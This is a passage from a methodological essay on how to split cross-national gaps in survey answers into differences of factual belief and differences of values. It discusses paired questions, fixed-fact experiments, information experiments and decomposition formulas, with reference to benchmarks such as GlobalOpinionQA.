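In both models, the survey produces one number that depends on at least two unknowns. The expectancy-value model has four unknowns even with only two consequences. Interviewing more people doesn't help. A survey of 100,000 respondents could establish that $R$ is exactly 30, but it would not show whether the ideal is 70 and the perceived level is 40, or the ideal is 90 and the perceived level is 60.

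A single answer does place some limits on both the ideal and the perceived level. If both must lie between 0 and 100, a relative preference of 30 means that the ideal is at least 30 and the perceived level is at most 70. These limits are tight only for extreme answers. Someone with a relative preference of 95 must want nearly the maximum and believe that almost nothing is being done. Most answers are far less extreme, and surveys record them coarsely. In Wlezien's data, between 25 and 50 percent of respondents chose "about the right amount", depending on the program and year, and this option includes people who lean toward more and people who lean toward less.

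The analyst therefore has to add an assumption or another measurement. If the analyst assumes that two populations have the same values, the whole gap between their answers must come from beliefs. Researchers who read a benchmark gap as a difference in values are instead assuming that the populations have the same beliefs, usually without stating it. If X and Y differ only in their beliefs, these researchers would conclude that the people of Y are nearly indifferent to growth, when they value it as much as the people of X do.

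Psychologists who use the expectancy-value model routinely ask about the belief and the evaluation separately. Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* includes an example for patients recovering from surgery, with one question on how likely it is that regular exercise will bring a faster recovery and another on how good or bad a faster recovery would be, both on seven-point scales. A third kind of question measures the attitude directly, by asking how good or bad it would be to exercise. Paired questions could likewise separate the belief from the evaluation in the free-market item.

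Ajzen has researchers build the list of consequences from a pilot study in which people write down whatever advantages and disadvantages come to mind. A cross-national study would need a pilot in every country. If people in country Y associate free markets with corrupt sales of state property and nobody in country X does, a questionnaire that asked only about growth and inequality would miss that belief, and its effect on their answers would look like a difference in values.

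### Where the belief scale puts its zero

Even separate questions leave a problem with the product. A researcher can score Ajzen's seven-point belief scale from 1 to 7 or from −3 to +3. The University of Pennsylvania's *Measuring Constructs*, a guide to these questionnaires, describes the second method. The respondent circles the same point either way, and the two scores always differ by 4. For most statistics such a constant is harmless, but in the product model it gets multiplied by the evaluations:

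$$\sum_i (b_i+c)\,e_i \;=\; A + c\sum_i e_i$$

The extra term depends on the sum of a person's evaluations, so it shifts people's scores by different amounts when their evaluations differ. If everyone has the same evaluations, every score shifts by the same amount and the gaps between scores stay the same.

To see the effect, we add a country Z, where people value growth at +3 and inequality at only −1, and hold both beliefs with strength 0.4. We then subtract 0.5 from the strength of every belief, so that the scale runs from −0.5 to +0.5.

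| Country | Value of growth, inequality | Belief in growth, inequality | Attitude, beliefs scored 0 to 1 | Attitude, beliefs scored −0.5 to +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +2, −3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Y | +2, −3 | 0.5, 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Z | +3, −1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

X and Y are still 1.5 points apart. But Z, which was slightly more favorable to free markets than X, is now 1.4 points less favorable, even though no respondent has changed an answer.

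The choice of scale changes the share of a gap that is attributed to beliefs. If people in Z adopted X's beliefs, their score would rise by 1.3 on either scale. But X's score minus Z's is −0.1 on the first scale and 1.4 on the second, which leaves −1.4 for values on the first and 0.1 on the second. Beliefs would therefore account for 93 percent of the gap on the second scale, while a percentage makes no sense on the first because the belief effect and the gap have opposite signs.

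A person who is certain that markets don't bring growth may hold the lack of growth against markets, in which case disbelief should count as a negative number. Treating belief strength as a probability gives it a natural zero, but this person's belief would then score zero and growth would drop out of their assessment of markets. Sparks, Hedderley and Shepherd (1991), in *Expectancy-value models of attitudes*, note that scoring beliefs from negative to positive gives higher correlations with attitudes than scoring them from zero up. This is some evidence for the negative-to-positive scale, at least for predicting attitudes, but it doesn't establish that zero means the same thing to a respondent in X as to one in Z.

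### Replies to the scaling problem

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades, and French and Hankins (2003) named it in *The expectancy-value muddle in the theory of planned behaviour*. That theory is Ajzen's account of how attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control lead to behavior. Newton, Newton and Ewing (2014) still complained, in *The dimensional salience solution to the expectancy-value muddle*, that the most common way of analyzing the products of belief and value scores gives uninterpretable results.

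The simplest remedy is to drop the products and use the beliefs alone. O'Sullivan, McGee and Keegan (2008) tested this as one of two options in *Comparing solutions to the 'expectancy-value muddle' in the theory of planned behaviour*. It is often reasonable in health research, because nearly every patient wants a faster recovery and the evaluations hardly vary. It is useless for comparing countries, because it assumes everyone has the same values, which is what is in dispute.

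O'Sullivan and colleagues also tested *optimal scaling*, which Ajzen has recommended. The researcher chooses the constant that sets the zero point where the products best match the attitudes people state directly. In *Constructing multiplicative measures of beliefs in the theory of planned behaviour*, Hardeman, Prevost and colleagues (2013) tried it on 365 people in a physical activity trial, who filled in questionnaires at the start, after six months and after a year. Optimal scaling gave widely different measures across the three occasions for perceived social pressure and for the emotional side of the attitude. The measure of social pressure was even negatively related to what people said when asked directly.

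When Hardeman and colleagues fixed the scales in advance in the same study, the choice between them made no difference to how well the products matched the direct measures, except for perceived control. That may be because people in an exercise trial value much the same outcomes, which would make the extra term in the equation nearly constant. National populations could easily differ more in what they value, so the result offers little reassurance about national surveys. Hardeman and colleagues advise researchers to establish that a product model fits at all before choosing a scale for it.

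To test whether beliefs and evaluations multiply to form attitudes, researchers usually fit a regression that predicts attitudes from beliefs, evaluations and their product, with a separate coefficient for each. They check whether adding the product improves the prediction. *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules* (Busemeyer and Jones, 1983) explains that moving a scale's zero point doesn't change this improvement, because the separate terms for beliefs and evaluations absorb the added constant. The equation's predictions don't change either. An analyst who wants to know how people in country Z would answer if they had country X's beliefs should therefore use the fitted equation instead of multiplying the raw scores. This corrects for a shift in the scale only if the shift is the same everywhere, so it doesn't help if people in one country habitually circle higher numbers than people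 in another.

Busemeyer and Jones nevertheless think the regression is inadequate for deciding whether two causes multiply. A product of two imprecise scores is more imprecise than either score, so a real product effect can escape detection. The measurement scales can also produce a product effect where none exists. Suppose attitude were the sum of belief $b$ and evaluation $v$, but the recorded numbers grew exponentially with what people felt. The recorded attitude would then be the product of the recorded belief and the recorded evaluation, because $e^{b+v}=e^b e^v$.

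Stretched scales could not produce a reversal, in which a stronger belief that markets bring growth makes people who like growth more favorable to markets and people who dislike growth less favorable. No stretching of the attitude scale will turn that product of belief and value into a sum. Busemeyer and Jones warn that the combinations needed to see such a reversal may be very rare in survey data. Such combinations are probably rare for growth, since a national sample is unlikely to include many people who think growth is bad.

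## Asking again with paired questions or fixed facts

To split a gap on a mixed item into differences in factual belief and differences in values, an analyst has to go back to respondents and collect the information the original question left out. The analyst can ask two questions, one about how things are and one about how they should be, or describe a case so fully that respondents only have to decide whether they approve. A third option is to tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents a true figure and compare their answers with those of the other half. All three methods cost far more than downloading a benchmark, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

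### "As is" and "should be"

Pew's questions to Russians about fair courts were a pair of this kind. A much larger set of pairs comes from GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), a study of culture and leadership. Between 1994 and 1997, about 170 collaborators surveyed some 17,000 managers in 62 societies, according to *What did GLOBE really measure?* (Hofstede, 2006). GLOBE was modeled on Geert Hofstede's own study of IBM employees.

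GLOBE scored each society twice on nine dimensions of culture. In one "as is" item for power distance, managers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether people in positions of power try to increase or decrease their social distance from less powerful people. In the matching "should be" item, later in the questionnaire, managers used the same scale to rate whether people in power *should* try to increase or decrease that distance. The team called the "as is" answers "practices" and the "should be" answers "values".

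This appears to be what the thermostat model requires. The first answer gives the perceived level and the second the ideal. If societies tend to live by their values, as Hofstede supposes, the two should also be positively correlated across countries.

Managers' ratings of how their society is and how it should be moved in opposite directions on seven of the nine dimensions. The correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.43 for power distance and −0.62 for uncertainty avoidance, which includes how far a society spells out what it requires of its citizens. The more managers said their society spelled out its rules, the less they said it should. Only gender egalitarianism had a significant positive correlation, at 0.32.

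Hofstede blames the "as is" answers. He argues that few people can compare their own society with others, so managers asked to describe theirs criticized it instead, and their descriptions reflected their ideals. He points out that in countries where his own measure shows a strong preference for clear rules, GLOBE's managers described their society's rules as unclear. The GLOBE team rejected the charge that its questions were too abstract and suggested that some form of deprivation might explain the pattern.

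Maseland and van Hoorn (2009), in *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices*, trace the correlation to the "should be" answers. They replace social distance in the power-distance items with society's consumption of bread. In a country whose government confiscates and destroys bread, people will say that those in power should increase its consumption. If the government then floods the country with bread, the same people will say that consumption should fall, even though their taste for bread has not changed. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that the more people have of something, the less they want another unit of it.

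Maseland and van Hoorn therefore distinguish a person's values, which are the weights they give to goods in general, from their *marginal preferences*, which are how much they want a little more of a good given what they already have. Someone who dislikes bread but has very little may want another loaf as much as a bread lover who has eaten too much. They argue that surveys of values mostly record marginal preferences. These are the same as Wlezien's relative preferences, but here they appear in answers to questions written specifically to measure values.

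A little algebra shows how large the problem could be. Suppose the "should be" answer $S$ is the ideal minus some fraction $k$ of the perceived level:

$$S = P^* - kP$$

If $k$ is 0, respondents report their ideal. If $k$ is 1, they report how much more they want. If ideals and perceived levels vary equally across countries and have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between the two answers is

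$$\text{corr}(P,S) = \frac{-k}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

A correlation of −0.43 then corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.5, and −0.62 to about 0.8. If societies tend to practice what they value, $k$ would have to be even higher to produce the same correlations.

The two populations in the welfare example both wanted support for the poor at 70, but one thought it stood at 40 and the other at 65. With a $k$ of 0.5, their "should be" answers would be 50 and 37.5. An analyst who took these answers as ideals would report a 12.5-point difference in values, although both populations wanted the same level of support.

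The correlations cannot settle who is right, because the same formula would hold if people's ideals distorted their descriptions instead. Maseland and van Hoorn reply that Hofstede's mechanism would make the two answers differ but not move in opposite directions. That seems too quick, because if people who want more rules see fewer of them around, their "as is" answers will fall as their "should be" answers rise. A better test would replace the "as is" answers with outside records where they exist. If scarcity drives the "should be" answers, they should fall as the recorded level rises, whereas Hofstede's account does not predict that fall. Both explanations could well be true to some degree, and *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, a 2010 commentary, was still comparing rival interpretations.

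Maseland and van Hoorn propose a different kind of question. Respondents imagine that their society no longer exists and choose one of four others, ranging from "very free" and "very unequal" to "not at all free" and "very equal". They therefore choose a state of affairs instead of a change from the present one. Respondents who want a country to be both free and equal can't express that preference, but the question measures how people trade freedom off against equality. Maseland and van Hoorn concede that respondents will probably never entirely disregard their present situation.

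### What bosses earn and what they should earn

Pay seems a better subject for paired questions, because respondents can answer in money. The International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same questions in many countries, asked people what they thought the chairman of a large company and an unskilled factory worker earned, and then what each should earn. Dividing the chairman's pay by the worker's in each pair of answers gives an estimated ratio and an ideal ratio.

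Kiatpongsan and Norton (2014), in *How Much (More) Should CEOs Make?*, analyzed what 55,238 people in 40 countries thought the ratio of CEO pay to workers' pay was and what they thought it should be. Americans estimated 30 to 1 and wanted 7 to 1, while the actual ratio was 354 to 1. Danes estimated 3.7 to 1 and wanted 2 to 1. For all the countries combined, the estimate was 10 to 1 and the ideal 4.6 to 1, according to The Conference Board's *CEOs Get Paid Too Much, According to Pretty Much Everyone*. Kiatpongsan and Norton found similar ideals among rich and poor and on the left and the right, and concluded that people everywhere want more equal pay.

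The Danish and American figures show why it helps to ask people for both the pay ratio they believe exists and the one they consider ideal. Americans' ideal ratio is more than three times the Danes', so by that measure they tolerate more inequality. But Americans look more egalitarian in the change they want, since they would cut the ratio they believe exists by about three quarters and Danes would cut theirs by less than half. A survey that asked only for ideal pay would measure the first difference, and one that asked only whether income differences were too large would measure something closer to the second.

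Pedersen and Mutz (2019), in *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality*, doubt that respondents' answers about ideal pay mean much. When people are unsure what number to give, they tend to start from one they already have in mind and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Here, respondents had just estimated what people earned. Those who consider inequality too great cut their estimates more, but they also start from higher ones, so their ideals end up near everyone else's. That would explain why left and right appear to agree on ideal pay.

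They reanalyzed 23,096 of the respondents. By itself, a person's view on whether income differences were too large explained practically none of the variation in ideal ratios. Adding the person's estimate of the actual ratio, with left-right position also in the model, raised the explained share to 48 percent. A respondent whose estimate was twice as high typically had an ideal about 47 percent higher. Moving from one end of the political scale to the other made a difference of only about 36 percent. (Both percentages are converted here from the logarithms that Pedersen and Mutz report.)

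If that relationship also held between countries, the difference between the American and Danish estimates would predict about 94 percent of the difference between their ideals. But that figure isn't a reliable measure of how much of that difference beliefs explain, because some people write large numbers for any question about executive pay, which would link the two answers without either causing the other.

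Pedersen and Mutz therefore ran an experiment with 577 Americans recruited online. Some estimated actual pay first, some gave their ideals first, and the rest learned the actual figures before giving their ideals. The order of the questions made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the anchoring explanation, though respondents may think of actual pay whether or not a survey mentions it. Supplying the actual figures raised the typical ideal to about 30 to 1, compared with between 11 and 15 to 1 in the other groups.

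The experiment also varied the unit. Respondents who gave their ideal pay levels in dollars typically favored a ratio of about 9 to 1 between a chief executive's pay and a worker's, while those who gave the chief executive's pay as a multiple of the worker's typically favored about 30 to 1. A study that asked in dollars in one country and in multiples in another would report a large difference in values even if people in both countries held the same views.

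The two sets of paired questions are biased in opposite directions. In GLOBE, "should be" falls as "as is" rises, but in the pay data the ideal rises with the estimate. One reason may be that GLOBE compares country averages, while Pedersen and Mutz compare individuals. The wording probably matters too. A scale from "increase" to "decrease" encourages people to answer relative to the present, while a blank space for a salary makes them look for a starting number. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't treat the second answer as a value independent of the first, and no single correction will work for both kinds of question.

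Paired questions are still worth asking. Each pair adds only one question, and with both answers from the same person, an analyst can at least compare people who gave the same "as is" answer. In the pay data, that comparison revealed the expected result. Among people with equal estimates, those who thought income differences were too large did want lower ratios.

### Stating the facts and asking for the judgment

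Pedersen and Mutz found that ideal ratios best matched the attitudes people expressed in words when everyone had been given the actual figures. This supports the second design, in which the researcher states the facts and asks only for the judgment. In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb used the term "informational assumptions" for the factual beliefs behind a moral judgment. Two parents who care equally about their children may disagree about spanking because only one thinks children learn from it. If both are asked to judge a case in which the child learns nothing, they no longer have that reason to disagree.

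Economists have used real money to study values across countries while holding the facts fixed. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden had Americans and Norwegians decide how to divide earnings between other people, and told them where the inequality came from and what it would cost to redistribute. Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. Both groups accepted far more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck, and the cost of redistribution hardly mattered to either. The two groups differed in what they considered fair but gave about the same importance to efficiency.

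This is much stronger evidence of a difference in values than any gap on a mixed item. When Americans object less than Norwegians to income differences in a poll, the reason may only be that they believe their rich have worked harder. In the experiment, the researchers decided who had worked and who had been lucky, so such a belief cannot explain the difference that remained.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, extended the design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants acted as spectators, deciding whether to redistribute between two real workers. The researchers varied whether the inequality came from performance or from luck, and whether redistribution had a cost. With both facts under control, three views of fairness can be told apart:

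- a *meritocrat* accepts inequality that reflects performance and rejects inequality that reflects luck,
- a *libertarian* accepts both,
- an *egalitarian* rejects both.

Worldwide, the source of inequality mattered substantially more than the cost of redistribution. Countries disagreed mostly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West. In China and India, a majority opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study's publication in September 2026.

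The team also asked separately about beliefs. *Fairness Across the World*, a project description from the Norwegian School of Economics, mentions a series of questions about why the rich are richer than the poor. People generally thought luck played a bigger role than merit, and they disagreed more about what redistribution costs. Almås and colleagues report that both fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality are key to explaining policy attitudes and how much governments redistribute.

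The combination is better than either part alone. The spectators' choices measure a standard with the facts held constant, and the questions about rich and poor measure what people think the facts are. An analyst can then see whether two countries that disagree about taxing the rich hold different standards or apply the same one to different beliefs. The second case does occur. Cappelen and Tungodden point out in a 2026 comment that people who share meritocratic ideals can still disagree strongly about inequality, as Folkestad (2026) reports in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*

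### What the description leaves open

A fixed-fact question controls only for the beliefs its description covers. Respondents make their own assumptions about everything else, and these may differ between countries.

Luck is a good example. The experimenters told spectators that a lottery had decided which worker got the bonus. An economist would take that to mean nobody deserved it, but a spectator who believes that luck comes from God or from conduct in an earlier life may think the winner did. Almås told the University of Zurich, where she works, that the team will study how far the differences in redistribution are associated with religious beliefs. If the association is strong, part of the apparent difference in values between India and Switzerland would be a difference in belief under this classification. The experiment would still have ruled out the more obvious explanation, that Indians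 and Swiss had different ideas about how the worker got the money.

Andre (2021) describes a related difficulty with merit. People who reward others for their choices do not correct for the circumstances that shaped those choices, because they can't know what the others would have done under equal circumstances. Similarly, respondents who are told only that one worker produced more don't know whether the other had a fair chance. The question could add that fact, but stating every relevant fact would soon make it too long for a telephone interview.

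The setting is also artificial, because a choice about one bonus between two strangers involves no government. Someone who would equalize the bonus may still oppose higher taxes because they expect officials to steal the money. The design is therefore good at measuring a person's standard of fairness but poor at predicting how they would answer a real policy question.

Still, different fixed-fact studies have produced similar findings. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway saw two children complete the same task, after which only one received money. Norwegians were far more inclined to divide the money equally. As in the case of the two workers, answers differed between countries even though everyone was given the same facts.

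### Naming a value and describing a case

Describing a case also avoids relying on everyone to understand an abstract phrase in the same way. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot for a survey of Sri Lankan values in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important, but they supported it more strongly when a question described a situation involving it. The team concluded that people were unfamiliar with the term and had not rejected the value.

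That is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. The paper gives no percentages for the two wordings, and a described situation can get more support because it is a mild case. A proper test would randomly assign respondents to see either the name or a situation, and would use several situations of varying difficulty.

The final survey, which 205 volunteers answered online, suggests that the problem went beyond one phrase. Political freedom had 43 percent support, peace 32 percent, democracy 11 percent and opposition to corruption 8 percent. It is unlikely that 92 percent of Sri Lankans don't mind corruption. Muthugala and colleagues caution against reading the low scores for political and civic items as a direct measure of how much these things matter to society.

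The team kept only values with more than 50 percent support and used the remaining 40 to label the examples on which it trained and tested language models. Democracy, political freedom, peace and opposition to corruption are not among them. Anyone who uses this material to adapt a model to Sri Lanka will leave out values that Sri Lankans may well hold, because of how the questionnaire was worded.

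### Correcting a belief for a random half

In the third design, all respondents answer the original question, but a random half first read a fact, such as the share of large fortunes in their country that were inherited. Because respondents are assigned at random, any systematic difference between the two groups' answers comes from reading the fact.

It is tempting to treat that difference as the belief part of the gap. If correcting people's beliefs moves their answers by two points, and two countries are 20 points apart, then beliefs would seem to explain a tenth of the gap. This is wrong, because the experiment may have changed beliefs much less than the countries differ in them. Let $\Delta b$ be the difference in belief between the countries, $\delta$ the change in belief that the information produced, and $E$ the resulting change in answers. If each point of belief has the same effect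 everywhere, then

$$\text{belief part of the gap} = E\,\frac{\Delta b}{\delta}$$

Suppose people in country X think that 70 percent of large fortunes are inherited, people in country Y think 30 percent are, and support for taxing the rich is 20 points higher in X. Researchers give a random half of the respondents in Y a higher figure. Some distrust it and others skim it, so their average belief rises by only five points, and their support rises by two. That is 0.4 points of support for each point of belief. At that rate, the 40-point difference in belief between the countries accounts for 16 points of the gap in support, or 80 percent of it.

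To use the formula, researchers have to measure $\delta$ by asking about the belief again after giving the information. Otherwise, a small change in policy views could mean either that the belief matters little or that hardly anyone changed their mind about the facts.

Averages can also hide an effect. If half the respondents had guessed too high and half too low, learning the true figure would shift their answers in opposite directions, and the average might not move even though every answer changed a lot. Researchers can avoid this by recording guesses beforehand and analyzing the high and low guessers separately.

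Even if a person completely changes one factual belief, their answer may stay the same because of another. Someone who learns that most fortunes are inherited may want to tax them in principle but still oppose the tax because they expect the rich to move their money abroad. The experiment would show no effect, and the analyst might conclude that this person values property rights above fairness, when the reason is a factual belief that the experiment didn't try to change.

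A large change in answers can also mislead. Pedersen and Mutz in effect ran an information experiment when they told one group about actual pay. Learning that inequality was far greater than most Americans suppose made people's ideals *less* equal. Few of them can have learned anything about why chief executives deserve more. If Pedersen and Mutz are right about anchoring, the number affected the answer without changing any belief about what is fair or how the economy works, and the formula would wrongly count this as the effect of a belief.

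Researchers also need large samples to detect small differences between the halves. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with opinion about evenly split, they need about 9,800 people in each half, or nearly 20,000 per country. The World Values Survey's minimum sample of 1,200 would reliably reveal only differences of about eight points or more, so a finding of "no significant effect" with such a sample does not show that beliefs are unimportant.

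### Which design to use

The choice depends on the claim the analyst wants to make.

Fixed facts are the best choice for claiming that two countries differ in their values, because only this design gives both populations the same case to judge. The description should cover whichever belief a skeptic would name first. An information experiment is the best choice for claiming that a particular belief moves an attitude, provided there is a fact that respondents can check and are likely to accept. It also gives the most direct evidence of how supplying facts would affect people's answers. Paired questions are the best choice for finding out how far apart two countries are in both beliefs and ideals, on many subjects and with little money, but researchers should treat the ideals as partly dependent on the beliefs. When there is money for two designs, fixed facts and separate belief questions go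 best together, as in the 60-country study.

If people in different countries use the answer scale differently, researchers can have everyone rate the same fictional cases, known as anchoring vignettes. Hofstede suspects that "as is" answers express ideology, and one way to test this is to pay respondents for correct answers.

The free-market item from GlobalOpinionQA can illustrate all three. The wordings below are new and would need testing.

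| Design | Wording | What a difference between countries would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | (a) Out of 100 people, how many are better off in a free market than they would be if the government controlled more of the economy? (b) How many would have to be better off for you to accept that some people are rich and some are poor? | A difference on (a) is a difference in belief. A difference on (b) is a difference in standards, unless people anchored on their answer to (a). |
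| Fixed facts | In an imaginary country, a free market would make 70 out of 100 people better off and 30 worse off. Those who gained would do so mainly through luck. Should the country adopt it? | A difference in standards, or in beliefs about something the description leaves out, such as what happens to the 30. |
| Information experiment | A random half first read how many households in their own country gained and lost income after a particular market reform. Everyone then answers the original item. | A difference between the halves within a country shows that the information matters there. The belief part of the gap between countries still has to be calculated. |

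In the fixed-fact version, researchers would vary the number of people who gain and replace "luck" with "hard work" for some respondents, to see which facts people in each country respond to. The paired version would show whether people in countries X and Y from the earlier example disagree because they expect different things of markets. If X averages 70 on the first question and Y averages 50, while both average 60 on the second, people in the two countries apply the same standard, but most in X agree while most in Y disagree.

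The information experiment suits this item least. Economists do not agree on a single figure for how many people a free market makes better off, so the researchers have to tell respondents about the effects of one reform instead. A respondent can accept that information and still think the reform was an exception.

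## Calculating the belief share from existing survey data

Paired questions, fixed-fact cases and information experiments all require new interviews. An analyst who can't pay for those can still get a rough estimate from an old survey if it asked the same people about a belief and about the policy in dispute. The *belief share* is the fraction of the gap between two countries' policy answers that disappears when the analyst adjusts the data so that both countries have the same beliefs. The rest of the gap, the *remainder*, includes differences in values, but also the effects of beliefs the survey didn't measure and of any national habits of answering questions.

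### Why country percentages are not enough

In an invented country A, 40 percent of people think success is mostly luck, and 56 percent want the government to redistribute income. In an invented country B, the figures are 70 and 81 percent. People in B may want more redistribution because more of them attribute success to luck. GlobalOpinionQA contains only country-level percentages like these.

They can't confirm the suspicion, because they don't show whether the people who believe in luck are the ones who want redistribution. In A, all of the believers in luck might want it, along with 27 percent of everyone else, or none of the believers might, along with 93 percent of everyone else. Under both patterns, 40 percent of A believes in luck and 56 percent wants redistribution. If A then acquired B's beliefs, and believers and nonbelievers kept their rates of support, support in A would rise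 by 22 points under the first pattern and fall by 28 under the second. The gap in support between A and B is 25 points, so the belief share could be anything from −112 to 88 percent.

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging answers within a country hides how much its people differ, and accept this as a necessary simplification. That may be tolerable for comparing a model with a country, but the differences among people in the same country are the main evidence for calculating a belief share.

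The analyst therefore needs *microdata*, meaning survey data with one record per respondent, or at least a table made from them. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, point out that the simplest version of the method requires only the proportions within each group. A pollster could publish those without revealing any individual's answers, and a benchmark could include them. GlobalOpinionQA does not, so the analyst has to go back to the original surveys. PLURAL's team, for example, worked with records from the World Values Survey. The same respondents must have been asked both questions, so the analyst can't pair a belief item from one Pew survey with an attitude item from another.

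### Choosing the belief question

A suitable belief question measures a belief that evidence could confirm or refute, at least in principle, and that plausibly affects the attitude. Respondents in the two countries should also answer it differently, because a belief that is equally common in both can't explain a gap in their attitudes.

Survey questions about beliefs relevant to an attitude are easier to find than questions that measure belief alone. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found that people who think the rich got their money through selfish behavior see inequality as unfair and support redistribution more. That belief clearly bears on the attitude, but "selfish" is a criticism as well as a description, so part of the difference in values would be counted as a difference in belief. A question about whether the rich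 got their money through luck contains less value judgment.

The Social Axioms Survey is a useful source of question wordings. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong began it because values surveys predicted behavior poorly, and they wanted to measure what people think is true about the world as well as what they think is good. Respondents rate 60 *social axioms*, which are general beliefs that one thing is related to another, on a five-point scale from "strongly believe" to "strongly disbelieve". In the original studies, the statements fell into five groups: social cynicism, social complexity, reward for application, religiosity and fate control. "Hard-working people will achieve more in the end" and "Fate determines one's successes and failures" would both suit a study of redistribution. An item on whether religion helps one understand the meaning of life would be harder to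 defend as purely factual.

Beliefs that go together across countries may have little to do with each other within any one country, so an analyst shouldn't use countries in place of people, for example by plotting 40 countries' belief percentages against their support percentages. In the same survey, the researchers found the five groups again when they analyzed individuals in 41 cultures, but only two groups when they analyzed the cultures' average scores.

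### Swapping the beliefs

With microdata, the analyst can tabulate support separately for each answer to the belief question. Suppose the result for A and B is this:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Think success is luck | 40% | 70% |
| Support for redistribution among them | 80% | 90% |
| Support among everyone else | 40% | 60% |
| Support overall | 56% | 81% |

The next step is to give A the beliefs of B while keeping A's support rates the same. Support in A becomes 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40, or 68 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 13, so beliefs account for 12 of the 25 points, or 48 percent of the gap.

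In general, let $p_k$ be the share of a country's people who give answer $k$ to the belief question, and $r_k$ the rate of support among them. The gap in overall support $S$ then divides exactly in two:

$$S_B-S_A=\underbrace{\sum_k (p_k^B-p_k^A)\,r_k^A}_{\text{beliefs}}+\underbrace{\sum_k p_k^B\,(r_k^B-r_k^A)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

In the example, the remainder is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 points. It comes from people who give the same answer about luck but still differ, on average, about redistribution.

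Social scientists call this the *Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published her version in 1955 to calculate, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their ages. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version and used it to study wage differences. Oaxaca and Eva Sierminska dislike the triple name because the methods are not the same in general, but they show that the methods coincide when the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory variable is a set of categories, as it is here. If the survey measured support on a ten-point scale, or belief as an estimate in percent, the analyst would need the regression version.

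### Whose support rates to use

The analyst could equally well have given B the beliefs of A. Support in B would then be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60, or 72 percent, and the gap would fall to 16 points. Beliefs would account for 9 points, or 36 percent of the original gap. This share is lower because believing in luck goes with 40 points more support in A but only 30 points more in B.

Nothing in the data favors one calculation over the other. Kitagawa used the average of the two countries' rates, which gives 10.5 points, or 42 percent. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents another option, which is to report three components. Changing only A's beliefs adds 12 points, changing only its support rates adds 16, and an interaction of −3 points brings the total to 25. The interaction can't be assigned to beliefs or values alone, because it arises only when both change. Reporting all three components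 is more honest than giving a single percentage, though less convenient.

The choice of country sometimes changes the sign of the result as well as its size. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for cases in which the explained part is positive with one group's rates and negative with the other's. They compared the mortality of men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset of intensive-care patients. With ordinary linear regression, either the explained or the unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two. With TabPFN, a more flexible, pretrained transformer model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

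With a single yes-or-no belief question, the belief part reverses only if people who hold the belief are more supportive than others in one country and less supportive in the other. An average of the two results would then be nearly meaningless. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and there is no good reason not to do so for a belief share.

If the survey has several belief questions, the order in which the analyst swaps the beliefs affects the share attributed to each. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, see no general reason to prefer any order and mention averaging over all of them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, uses the same averaging.

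Their main finding is that two popular methods for breaking a complicated model into the contributions of separate variables, functional ANOVA and Accumulated Local Effects, can make a shift in beliefs alone look like a change in how people respond to those beliefs. This happens because both methods measure a variable's effect relative to the population at hand. Applied to surveys, they could show a difference in values concerning luck between two countries whose people respond to beliefs about luck in exactly the same way. These errors cancel in the total, so they don't affect the overall belief share, but they may distort a belief-by-belief breakdown.

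### Points or distance

The choice of measure also changes the result, even with the same survey answers and the same swap. The benchmark uses the Jensen-Shannon distance instead of percentage points. The distance between A and B is 0.231, and it falls by 45 percent, to 0.127, after A receives B's beliefs. Some researchers leave out the final square root and report the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which falls by 70 percent.

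The divergence is higher because it grows roughly with the square of the gap, so the first few points an analyst removes reduce it far more than the last few. This also makes the order of the swaps matter much more. If A receives B's support rates first, which brings it to 72 percent, and then B's beliefs, the beliefs close the last nine points of the gap, which make up only 15 percent of the original divergence.

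| Measure of the gap | Belief share, beliefs swapped first | Belief share, beliefs swapped last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 45% | 39% | 42% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 70% | 15% | 42% |

The agreement in the last column has a mathematical reason. If a measure is the square of the point gap, and beliefs account for a fraction $s$ of the points in either order, then swapping beliefs first removes $1-(1-s)^2$ of the measure and swapping them last removes $s^2$. The average of the two is exactly $s$. With real distributions the average is only approximately $s$, and the approximation gets worse when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but it is still much safer to compare across studies than the share from a single order. Anyone who reports that beliefs explain 70 percent of a divergence should at least mention that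 the same calculation in points gives less than half.

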